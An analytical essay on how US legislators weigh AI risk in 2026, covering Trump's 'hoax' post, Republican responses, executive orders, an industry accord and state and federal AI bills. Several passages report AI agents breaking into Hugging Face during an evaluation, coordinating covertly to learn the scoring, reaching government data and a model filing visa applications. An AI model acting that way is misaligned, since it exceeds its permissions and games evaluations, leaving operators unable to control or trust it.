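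Republicans and Democrats shared the largest worry, that AI could destroy humanity. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would act before "the house is on fire". Many members were also uneasy about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had just restricted because of its hacking ability. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members that he didn't think AI would kill us but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

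### Reactions to new facts

Lieu and Moran introduced a bill requiring an off switch for the most advanced AI models on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a security incident involving two of its models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Both were already worried about advanced AI, so the incident may have changed what they thought Congress would pass more than how dangerous they thought AI was.

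Hawley and his Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, tied their view to evidence more explicitly. They wrote in a September letter that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" that such agents could damage the country's cyber infrastructure (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their claim was proportionate, because the break-ins are strong evidence that agents can break into computer systems, and the senators did not present them as proof of coming extinction. But they had proposed their testing bill before the hacking, so it strengthened a position they already held. A legislator who had dismissed the danger and then changed sides would be better evidence of learning.

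That same month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months, wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days. Coxon had given up his shares in the company, which makes it easier to believe he was sincere, and current employees backed him up. But the warnings were evidence of what some insiders thought and contained little new information about what the models could do. A member who already knew that many AI researchers feared extinction had reason to become somewhat more worried but little reason to panic.

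### Disagreement within the parties

Democrats who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about what to do. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft bill that would set national safety rules and suspend some state laws. The same day, Lieu and the two other leaders of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a Democratic group, replied in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York wanted to halt data-centre construction until Congress had regulated AI. In September 2026 Landsman called the task "so straightforward" compared with fixing the deficit, although his own party had disagreed about how to do it.

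Republicans are also divided over whether platforms should be liable for harm to children and how to protect creators whose work trains AI, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). Some positions cross party lines. Mollenkamp reports in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* that Hawley rejected Sanders's plan for government ownership of AI companies but was open to taxing them to pay for a public fund.

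Contrary to the usual view, Reason argues that Republican bills tend to regulate the technology while Democratic bills target people who misuse it. But most of its Republican examples are bills from Hawley, an unusually active senator whose record is a poor guide to his party's.

### Does technical training make members more worried?

The January analyst suggested that members who understand AI fear it, citing the technical backgrounds of three of the most worried. Foster used neural networks in physics research in the 1990s, Lieu has a computer science degree, and Beyer has been studying for a master's in machine learning.

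This reasoning looks for training among the worried members, but a fair test would start from everyone with training. That would include Obernolte, who earned an advanced degree in AI in 1997 and is the only current member with one, according to CSIS's *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation*. He is not among the 21 members whom the analyst listed as taking AGI seriously, although he helped write a bill on catastrophic risk.

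Four people are too few to show whether training matters, and these four disagree. The three who are worried are all Democrats, and nearly every Democrat on that list was worried, with or without training. Beyer began his degree while in Congress, so his concern may have led him to study rather than the reverse. Experience with the neural networks of the 1990s is also limited preparation for judging a frontier model.

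### What public statements leave out

Politicians' public statements may differ from their beliefs. One senior House Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," but only after Solender had promised anonymity. The lawmaker added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Saying so openly might have annoyed colleagues who were demanding action, so doubt among Democrats is probably more common than their statements suggest. Republicans may hide worry to avoid annoying colleagues who oppose action.

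Members' statements also pass through their staff. Offices that asked Mathur for a softer label may have been correcting a mistake, or protecting the member from voters and donors. An anonymous House Democratic aide described this kind of political calculation in Axios' *AI+ Government*, weighing the "political upside" of condemning data centres against the risk of seeming one-sided.

AI may have written some of the speeches members give. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* analysed the entire Congressional Record, the official account of what members say, and found that members and their staff now use AI widely. AI-written speeches were more socially progressive, even after accounting for each member's ideology. Studies that classify members' views from these speeches are therefore partly classifying text written by a chatbot.

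The setting in which members speak also pushes them towards conflict. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of questions and answers from congressional hearings, describes hearings as a stage for partisan conflict as well as a means of oversight. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025), which covers about 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 newsletters from members, shows that their rhetoric became more partisan between 2009 and 2022. Some of the party division over AI may therefore come from this general increase in partisan rhetoric.

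Remarks that bring the speaker no obvious advantage are better evidence of what members think than the usual speeches about beating China or attacks on billionaires. Crane gained little with his party by asking whether the AI race might end in destruction, and Moore gained little by doubting a slogan that his colleagues repeat.

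## How Republicans responded when the president called AI danger a hoax

In September 2026, Republican members of Congress received strong evidence that AI could be dangerous and, within days, a strong cue from their party to ignore it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand created a similar situation in a survey experiment, where people heard an argument and also learned that their party's leader disagreed with it. In Congress, though, nobody controlled what members heard or recorded what they had thought beforehand.

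### From the break-in to the "hoax" post

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. This was a real but limited loss of control. It is much weaker evidence that AI could wipe out humanity, but anyone who had assumed that AI agents would stay within their operators' limits had good reason to reconsider.

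By 11 September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned that their companies' products might threaten human existence. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. According to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also wanted more government oversight.

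PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Trump's first response, on 13 September, was to accept that AI needed some regulation, though he gave no specifics and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". A day later he posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

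In the full post, which Solender links to, Trump likened the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Every Republican in Congress knew which side the party had taken in those fights, so the comparisons were a very clear party cue, though they were not evidence about AI. Trump's claim was also too broad, because "all other things bad" would include the break-in at Hugging Face, which had already happened. Nothing made AI safer between 13 and 14 September, so new evidence can't explain why his tone hardened overnight.

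### Who followed the president

On 15 September, Speaker Mike Johnson called the industry's fears of extinction overstated and said that companies could police themselves. He also defended Trump's post by interpreting it more narrowly, telling reporters that the president was only saying "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Many AI researchers would agree that human extinction within ten years is unlikely.

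Johnson is one of the few Republicans whose statements from just before and just after the post can be compared. On the evening of 13 September he wrote that "we all have a sense of urgency to create guardrails" (Boudreaux, 2026, *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*). Two days later he was emphasising self-regulation. The shift looks like following the president's cue, but his emphasis changed more than his position, since on the 13th he had also played down the fears and warned Congress not to smother innovation.

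Republicans on the House Science Committee echoed the president in a message on the day of his post. Rich McCormick of Georgia and Brian Babin of Texas, who head the committee, shared it. The message was about possible foreign influence behind opposition to data centres, which Trump had also called a conspiracy, but it did not mention AI taking over the world.

Other Republicans openly disagreed with Trump. More than a dozen told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's summary. Ralph Norman of South Carolina did not think the concerns were a hoax, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said lawmakers shouldn't be "cavalier" about them. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried that AI systems could become like "an independent species" that no longer worked for people. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina suggested that whoever was telling the president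 the danger was a hoax should look at what Anthropic and other companies had seen.

Of these replies, Tillis's does best on the evidence test because he pointed to something people could examine. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Someone who thought AI was harmless could have made the same judgement about voters.

The table lists what six leading Republicans said about the danger and, separately, the remedies they favoured. It draws on Raw Story, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026).

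| Republican | View of the danger or the warnings | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Johnson | Fears of extinction are overstated | Companies regulate themselves |
| Thom Tillis | The danger is "a real thing" | Industry writes rules, and Congress makes some of them law |
| Josh Hawley | AI agents can badly damage cyber infrastructure | A federal programme to test advanced models |
| Tim Sheehy (Montana) | AI will change the world more than any other technology of the era | Some guardrails, but no slowdown |
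| Ted Budd (North Carolina) | Companies may be creating demand for their own security products | No slowdown, but more engineering work on safety |
| Ted Cruz | Large companies seem to want protection from competitors | A bill he is writing with senators of both parties |

Tillis and Johnson disagreed about whether the danger was real, but both wanted industry to take the lead. Budd distrusted the warnings but still wanted companies to work harder on safety. Only Hawley, who had proposed his testing programme before the summer's hacking, wanted the government to lead. A Republican could therefore reject the word "hoax" without moving far from the president's policy, which probably made the word easier to reject.

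### Were the warnings self-interested?

Several Republicans dismissed the warnings because of who was giving them. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Cruz called much of what he heard "rent-seeking", meaning attempts to profit from favourable government rules instead of from better products. He argued that large companies wanted regulation that would lock in their dominance. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, companies often asked him to regulate them, and that it always meant they wanted less competition.

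This argument is worth taking seriously. Scott was reasoning from experience, and it is rational to discount claims from a source with a stake in the matter, as long as the listener does so whatever the source concludes.

Distrust of AI companies is a reason to ignore their warnings, but it doesn't justify Trump's conclusion that the danger is a hoax. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that some AI danger is real, and is certain that the companies would issue the same warnings whether it was real or not. The warnings then give him no evidence either way, so his estimate should stay at 5%. For the warnings to lower it to 1%, he would have to think companies are about five times as likely to warn of the danger when it doesn't exist as when it does, and nobody offered evidence of that.

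The rent-seeking argument also doesn't explain all the evidence. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, had given up his shares in the company. The break-in at Hugging Face embarrassed OpenAI, and it happened regardless of why people discussed it afterwards.

Cruz suspects that regulation would enrich AI companies, but Trump thought it would ruin them. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Leaders who call for strong rules are more credible if those rules would hurt their companies, and less credible if their companies would profit. Both men could be partly right, since a company might gain from light rules and suffer under strict ones, so a legislator would need to look at what each company was asking for. Amodei, for instance, wanted development to slow down, which would delay his own company's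 products, although a slowdown that applied to every company might also protect its lead.

Scott also told Raw Story that people with families shouldn't build something that would kill those families. He seems to be arguing that the builders can't believe what they say about the danger. Some probably don't, but a person who expects rivals to build the technology anyway may think it safer to take part than to leave it to them.

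Distrusting AI companies is also in tension with letting them police themselves, because someone who thinks they would exaggerate a danger for profit should expect them to hide one for profit too. This applies less to Johnson, who called the fears overstated but didn't accuse the companies of lying. Cruz would be more consistent if he supported rules that don't favour large companies, or independent checks of the companies' claims.

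Democrats also trusted the companies selectively. Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey said people were paying attention because businesses don't normally raise concerns about their own products, but Senator Mark Warner of Virginia thought the industry's voluntary pledges were inadequate. It is reasonable to trust a company more when it admits a fault than when it promises to behave only if the admission hurts the company, and Kim would need to answer Cruz on that point.

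### What the administration did

The administration's actions were more consistent than the president's posts. Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, after postponing it in May and more than three months before he called AI danger a hoax. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can impose duties on private companies only where an existing law allows it.

Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, though they could offer less time or none. Early drafts had set the access period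 at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The order also states that this part does not authorise compulsory licences or government approval of new models. It requires binding directives on cyber defence, but these cover the government's own civilian computer systems. Trump later posted that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and the order does direct the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to hack. The laws for such prosecutions are better suited to criminals who use AI as a tool than to AI agents that hack without being told to.

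On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump signed another order and announced an accord with the industry. The order makes "Super Intelligence" the official term in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). In the accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised internal controls, outside audits and board reviews. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start".

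webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord in terms that make clear it is not legally binding. The White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But on the day of the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports.

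On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. By 16 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force had told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". That instruction has no more legal force than the accord unless a statute backs it.

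The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a list. The table combines the dates from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) with the earlier steps.

| Date | Step | Who has to act | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2026 | Test models' hacking ability and defend federal systems | Federal agencies | Binding |
| 2 June 2026 | Give the government up to 30 days' early access | Developers of covered models | Voluntary |
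| 29 September 2026 | Replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" | Federal agencies | Binding |
| 29 September 2026 | Adopt internal controls, outside audits and board review | Six companies | Voluntary |
| 31 December 2026 | Form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls | Six companies | Voluntary |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Six companies | Voluntary |
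| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Six companies | Voluntary |

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six companies. So the administration's policy is binding only on the government, and it restrains companies only if they agree.

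Still, the White House was acting as though some of the danger was real. The June order mainly concerned hacking, which a person can worry about while thinking that an AI takeover is a fantasy. By October the Force was asking about models that misbehave on their own. A president can consistently deny that AI will destroy humanity and still want to know when it applies for visas, but wanting to know that is hard to reconcile with dismissing "all other things bad".

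### Did Republicans move with the White House?

The sequence of events suggests that the accord was not a reversal by Trump. Johnson told reporters on 15 September, a day after the "hoax" post, that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. Johnson and Tillis had each proposed that day that companies set their own rules first, and the accord was close to that. The White House therefore reached a policy position that leading Republicans in Congress already held, whether or not they agreed with the word "hoax".

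Hawley had also noticed the overlap. He said on the 15th that the administration was already doing some testing informally. He welcomed this and wanted "a little more process around it".

It is harder to tell whether Republicans' beliefs about the danger changed. The remarks quoted here date from 13 to 23 September, before the accord, so they can't show whether the members who had scoffed at the warnings became more worried once the president was asking companies for audits. If Cruz or Scott now praised the auditors without citing new evidence, that would suggest they were following the president's cue. Even then, they might be responding to new evidence they hadn't cited. By the time of the accord, Nextgov, which published Robles's report, had also reported that OpenAI agents had accessed Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission data and tried to hack an Education Department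 website.

### One episode without a control group

No one can know how many Republicans would have told reporters they were worried if Trump had kept quiet about the same warnings. Perhaps three dozen would have done so instead of one dozen, or perhaps fewer than a dozen, because his post gave reporters a reason to ask.

"More than a dozen" is about one in twenty of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and those who broke with Trump in September may not have changed their minds. In June, before the break-in, the warnings and the "hoax" post, NOTUS sorted members by their statements and labelled up to 17 of 118 Republicans critical of AI. The September dissenters may largely have been people who were already uneasy, as Hawley certainly was. If so, speaking up shows some independence from Trump's cue without showing that events changed their views.

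Coverage also depended on which Republicans reporters quoted. Raw Story, a left-leaning site, published an article on 18 September about widespread Republican resistance to Trump's view, and another five days later about Republicans scoffing at the warnings about AI. Both articles were accurate about the people in them, but most Republicans appeared in neither. Roll Call reported that Senate Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September.

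The election was seven weeks away, and polls in those weeks showed that voters wanted more action on AI. Some Republicans were clearly responding to voters. *Trump's adamant AI stance* (Leubsdorf, 2026), a newspaper column, gives the example of Texas governor Greg Abbott, a strong Trump supporter in a tight race. Abbott reversed his earlier position and urged state regulators to stop issuing new permits for data centres.

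Electoral pressure explains less about the senators. None of the eight Republican senators discussed above was seeking re-election that November. Tillis was retiring, so he also had little to fear from annoying the president. The others' terms ran until 2029 or 2031. The senators still cared which party would control the Senate, but neither Kennedy, who was worried, nor Cruz, who was sceptical, had votes of his own to win that autumn.

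Republicans who disagreed with Trump took less political risk than they might have, because no vote followed. The House left that week for a recess lasting until after the election, and John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, saw no AI proposal ready for a vote. The episode is good evidence that some Republicans did not treat the president's view as final, but poor evidence of how many would have voted against him.

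### Whether Democrats followed a cue too

Democrats may also have been reacting to Trump, since opposing him is usually popular in their party. Fox News claimed in a headline that Democrats had embraced AI's growth "before Trump came along". Some Democrats' replies in September were certainly about him. Steny Hoyer of Maryland said that Trump calls almost everything he disagrees with a hoax. That may be a fair reason to give the word little weight, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. James Walkinshaw of Virginia quoted the president's post when he demanded that the House stay in session, though he also cited the researchers' warnings.

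The timing counts against the simplest version of this charge. Dozens of members, mostly Democrats, were calling for urgent action by 11 September, two days before Trump's milder remarks and three days before his "hoax" post, so their alarm can't have been a reaction to either. Democrats were also backing bills with Republicans, including Hawley, who agrees with Trump on much else.

The charge is harder to dismiss if it means that Democrats gradually came to associate AI with Trump, who has favoured light regulation of it throughout his term. Most Democrats already appeared critical of AI in the June classification, whereas the House task force had reached agreement across the parties in 2024, under a Democratic president. But AI systems also became far more capable between 2024 and 2026. Either change could have made Democrats more worried, but only the association with Trump would lead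 them to relax under a Democratic president who favoured the industry.

Tim Kaine of Virginia kept the two questions separate better than most. He said Trump didn't know what he was talking about, but added that there was no need to be "complete doomsdayers" either.

Democrats risked little by expressing alarm about AI. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. As the minority, they could ask for this without agreeing on what the safeguards should be, and Johnson's refusal gave them a campaign issue. They will have the majority from January and will then have to choose a bill.

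## Bills and votes in the states and in Congress

Legislators commit themselves more by voting than by talking to reporters, and state legislatures have voted on AI far more often than Congress has. The records of state bills also include testimony and amendments, which can show what won or lost a party's support.

### Five state laws

Besides surveying state legislators, Jacobson and colleagues traced how five AI laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. They looked for partisan triggers, which are features of a debate that set off existing party divisions. The four they examined were how people define the problem, which policy tool a bill uses, who takes part in the debate, and the bill's policy area.

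| Law | What it required | Who had to comply | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the documents behind software used in bail decisions | Courts and software suppliers | Unanimously in favour |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent before AI reviews a job applicant's video interview | Employers | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race when AI alone decides who gets an interview | Employers | A small group of Republicans against |
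| Colorado, 2021 | Tests for discrimination in insurance pricing, with reports to the state | Insurers | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on buying facial recognition, with interim rules | Police and public schools | Republicans divided |

Idaho's law dealt with software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. The sponsor, Republican Representative Chaney, originally wanted to require proof that the software was free of bias. Supporters told a House committee that the software could discriminate by race. Another representative denied this, and a lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys said that the existing bail system was unfair in ways that mattered more than a theoretical problem with algorithms. The bill narrowly got out of committee. Chaney then dropped the requirement to prove the software unbiased but kept the public's right to inspect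 its documents, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed that version unanimously.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators could agree once the problem was described as secrecy instead of racial bias. But Chaney's amendment also changed what the bill required. It was unclear how anyone would prove that software was free of bias, so a legislator could reasonably have found the first version unworkable and the second sensible. The votes therefore can't show whether the new description changed legislators' minds.

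Jeff Clayton, one of the bill's main supporters, was central to drafting and amending it. He also had money at stake, because he ran the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail. Those companies lose business when courts release more people without bail. Industries that AI threatens can therefore push Republicans towards regulating it, whatever those Republicans think of its risks.

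Illinois regulated the use of AI in hiring in 2019 and made its rules more demanding two years later. The 2019 law only required employers to tell applicants about the AI and get their consent, and two representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered their support. The 2021 amendment required employers who relied entirely on AI to choose interviewees to report the race and ethnicity of the people who applied, got interviews and got jobs. It had no enforcement provisions, and a Republican named Wheeler defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". Some of his colleagues still thought it too great a burden on small businesses and voted against it. They may also have disliked its focus on race, which was not part of the 2019 law.

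Colorado's two laws allow a closer comparison because the state passed them a year apart. At the hearings on the insurance pricing bill, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or wanted radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. Every Republican vote was against the bill.

All six academics who testified on facial recognition the following year favoured restricting it. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from a security trade association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. A representative of the state's police chiefs wanted a pause on new purchases until there were rules. Some of the loudest Republican critics of the insurance law voted for the facial recognition bill, although it was stricter.

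Jacobson and colleagues think that the academics may have helped, which would fit their survey, in which both parties gave academics the same rank on AI's social effects. A simpler explanation fits all five votes about as well. Republicans readily supported laws that restrained the government or cost businesses little, and resisted laws that gave businesses new duties. The facial recognition law was strict, but it restrained police and schools. If that explanation is right, these Republicans were voting on a long-held preference about government and business, and we can infer little from their votes about how dangerous they thought AI was. Five laws are too few to tell which explanation is right.

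### Choosing where to have the argument

Most areas of policy, such as insurance or criminal justice, have their own officials, lobbyists and experts who have argued with one another for years. Political scientists call such a group a policy subsystem. AI affects many areas, so supporters of an AI bill can often choose which group will debate it. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". For example, Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which kept the debate from becoming another fight about policing.

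Something similar happened in Idaho when a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid decisions. The lawsuit interested legislators who had opposed the bail bill, and the debate moved from crime to how government uses AI. The lawsuit was evidence that an algorithm had already caused trouble in their own state, so legislators who took the bill more seriously after hearing about it met the evidence test.

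Bipartisan support for light AI rules may not last. Jacobson and colleagues distinguish hard governance, meaning formal government regulation, from soft governance, meaning less formal government oversight. They count light requirements such as notice and consent as soft, even when a law makes them compulsory. Both parties can vote for soft governance for opposite reasons. A Republican may hope that a notice requirement will make AI hiring respectable and head off stricter rules, while a Democrat may support it as a first step towards them. Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, feared that notice alone would give employers cover to use AI without addressing discrimination. Jacobson and colleagues warn that such votes may reflect a "pseudo-consensus" that breaks down when legislators consider more detailed rules. They studied only bills that became law, so they can't tell how often party divisions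 stop an AI bill altogether.

### Votes on 32 AI bills

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues collected 32 final votes on AI from 2019 to 2022 for a larger study, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, which includes bills that failed. They divided the bills into those meant to protect consumers, for instance from discrimination by an algorithm, and all others, such as a Utah bill for AI partnerships between universities and companies.

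Party made no clear difference on the other bills. On consumer protection, being a Republican lowered the estimated chance of voting yes from 99.8% to 84%, after accounting for ideology and economic conditions, so a typical Republican was still very likely to support a consumer-protection bill. The figures cover only bills that reached a final vote, which usually pass, and leave out proposals too divisive to get that far. Eleven of the 18 consumer-protection bills came from California and Illinois, where Republicans were in the minority and had less influence over what the bills contained. Republicans may vote differently on AI bills they write themselves.

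Parinandi and colleagues also found that AI was becoming a more partisan issue. Early votes on AI divided the parties less than votes on other subjects did, but by 2022 AI votes divided them more. The increase is barely statistically significant by the usual test. It may also partly reflect a change in the bills rather than in legislators' opinions, because consumer protection bills, which are more divisive, made up seven of the 14 AI bills in their list for 2019 and six of the seven for 2022.

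States were also less likely to pass AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators worried about seeming indifferent to jobs. If so, whether a state acted depended partly on the economy rather than on how dangerous AI was. The inflation result is shaky because the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. It therefore compares only a handful of unusual years around the pandemic.

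State legislatures have considered many more AI bills since then. Parinandi and colleagues' data contain 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. By mid-May 2025, legislators in 45 states had considered nearly 600 draft bills that year, according to a count by a group that favours regulation, cited in The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). The two counts may use different definitions of an AI bill, and neither shows how the parties voted. But the growth helps explain why some members of Congress wanted to stop the states from regulating AI.

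### The moratorium in the House

In May 2025 Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. He argued that the ban would resolve a patchwork of state rules. Under a special budget procedure, the Senate could pass the bill by a simple majority, without Democratic votes.

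The committee approved the bill 30 to 24 along party lines, and the full House passed it 215 to 214 on 22 May. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, an exemption for state laws with criminal penalties was added before the House vote.

These votes may not reflect a party division over AI, because the ban took up only a page or two of an enormous bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she had not known the ban was in it. At a June hearing covered by MeriTalk, she said she thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border security". Other members may also have missed the ban. Even those who knew about it might have voted for the bill because of its tax cuts, or against it because of its health care cuts.

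Once Greene knew about the ban, she objected to it because she wanted to preserve the states' powers. She also pointed out that even experts didn't know what AI might become capable of, the Washington Examiner reported. She promised to vote against the bill if it came back with the ban, which was a serious threat because the House had passed it by one vote.

There is a good case for one national rule. A company that serves the whole country might otherwise have to follow 50 different laws, and someone very worried about AI could prefer a single strict federal law to a collection of weak state ones. But the House bill contained no federal law to replace the state ones, as Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, complained in a floor speech on 3 June (*AI Civil Rights Act*, Congressional Record, 2025). To support the ban on its merits, a member had to expect either that AI would need few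 new rules before 2035 or that Congress would write them in time. The first expectation required a lot of confidence, given how fast AI was changing, and the second depended on a Congress that had so far passed very little on AI.

### How the Senate arrived at 99 to 1

The Senate never voted on the House's version. Its own version would only have kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Democrats argued that states could also lose money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reports that Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, denied this. Some Republicans worried about broadband money too, and others thought their states already had valuable AI laws, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium*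 (2025).

On 29 June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It shortened the pause to five years and exempted general laws on subjects such as children's online safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness. Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act, which the country music industry wanted to stop AI from copying singers' voices without consent.

The full text in the Congressional Record (2025) shows why the exceptions failed to reassure people. They covered a state law only if it dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", so a company could challenge a child safety law as too burdensome. The text also allowed a federal official to take back grant money from a state that accepted the new funds and then broke the pause. It did not clearly limit this power to the new funds, so the worry about broadband money was reasonable.

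Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, to propose removing the whole section. Cruz withdrew the compromise. He told the Senate that many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, and suggested approving Blackburn's amendment by a voice vote, which records no names. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead. The amendment passed by 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025).

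### What the 99 to 1 vote is evidence of

Cruz, who had fought for the moratorium for weeks, voted to remove it. The only senator who voted to keep it was Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. In September 2026, Tillis called the danger from AI "a real thing" while Cruz was accusing large companies of rent-seeking. Tillis might have become more worried in the 14 months after the vote, or he might have wanted national rules all along. Either way, ranking senators by this vote would make Cruz appear more concerned about AI than Tillis.

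The size of the majority is misleading too. Democrats held 47 seats and all opposed the moratorium, so four Republicans were enough to remove it. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) describes the Republican opposition as "a handful" and a "small rebellion". Once Cruz had conceded, the other Republicans had nothing to gain by voting to keep the moratorium. Anywhere from four to 52 Republican senators may therefore have really objected to it.

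Many of the senators might have voted the other way a few hours earlier. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. He had a reason to exaggerate, but *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, also thought it had looked as though it might survive. Its prospects changed because Blackburn left the deal, as no new evidence about AI appeared that night.

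Opponents of the moratorium also had quite different reasons, and some of these would make sense to a person who thought AI was harmless.

| Objection | Who raised it | What it implies about AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| States should keep their powers | Republican governors, Greene | Nothing |
| States could lose broadband money | Cantwell, other Democrats and some Republicans | Nothing |
| States protect children online | Blackburn, parents of children who had died | Worry about present harms, from AI and other products |
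| States protect artists' voices and likenesses | Blackburn | Worry about imitation by AI |
| States protect consumers from robocalls and deepfakes | Cantwell | Worry about present misuse |
| Nobody knows what AI may be able to do | Greene | Worry about future systems |

The governors' objection had particular weight among Republicans. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, led 17 Republican governors in writing to congressional leaders against the moratorium, according to Government Technology. Governors have an interest in keeping their powers, so even one who doesn't want to regulate AI may object when Congress forbids states to do so.

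Children's safety was a more direct concern about AI. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would give companies a licence to sell dangerous products. Senators of both parties had good reason to take these AI risks seriously. But wanting to protect children from chatbots doesn't imply concern about loss of control or weapons, and none of the main arguments in the final debate was about either.

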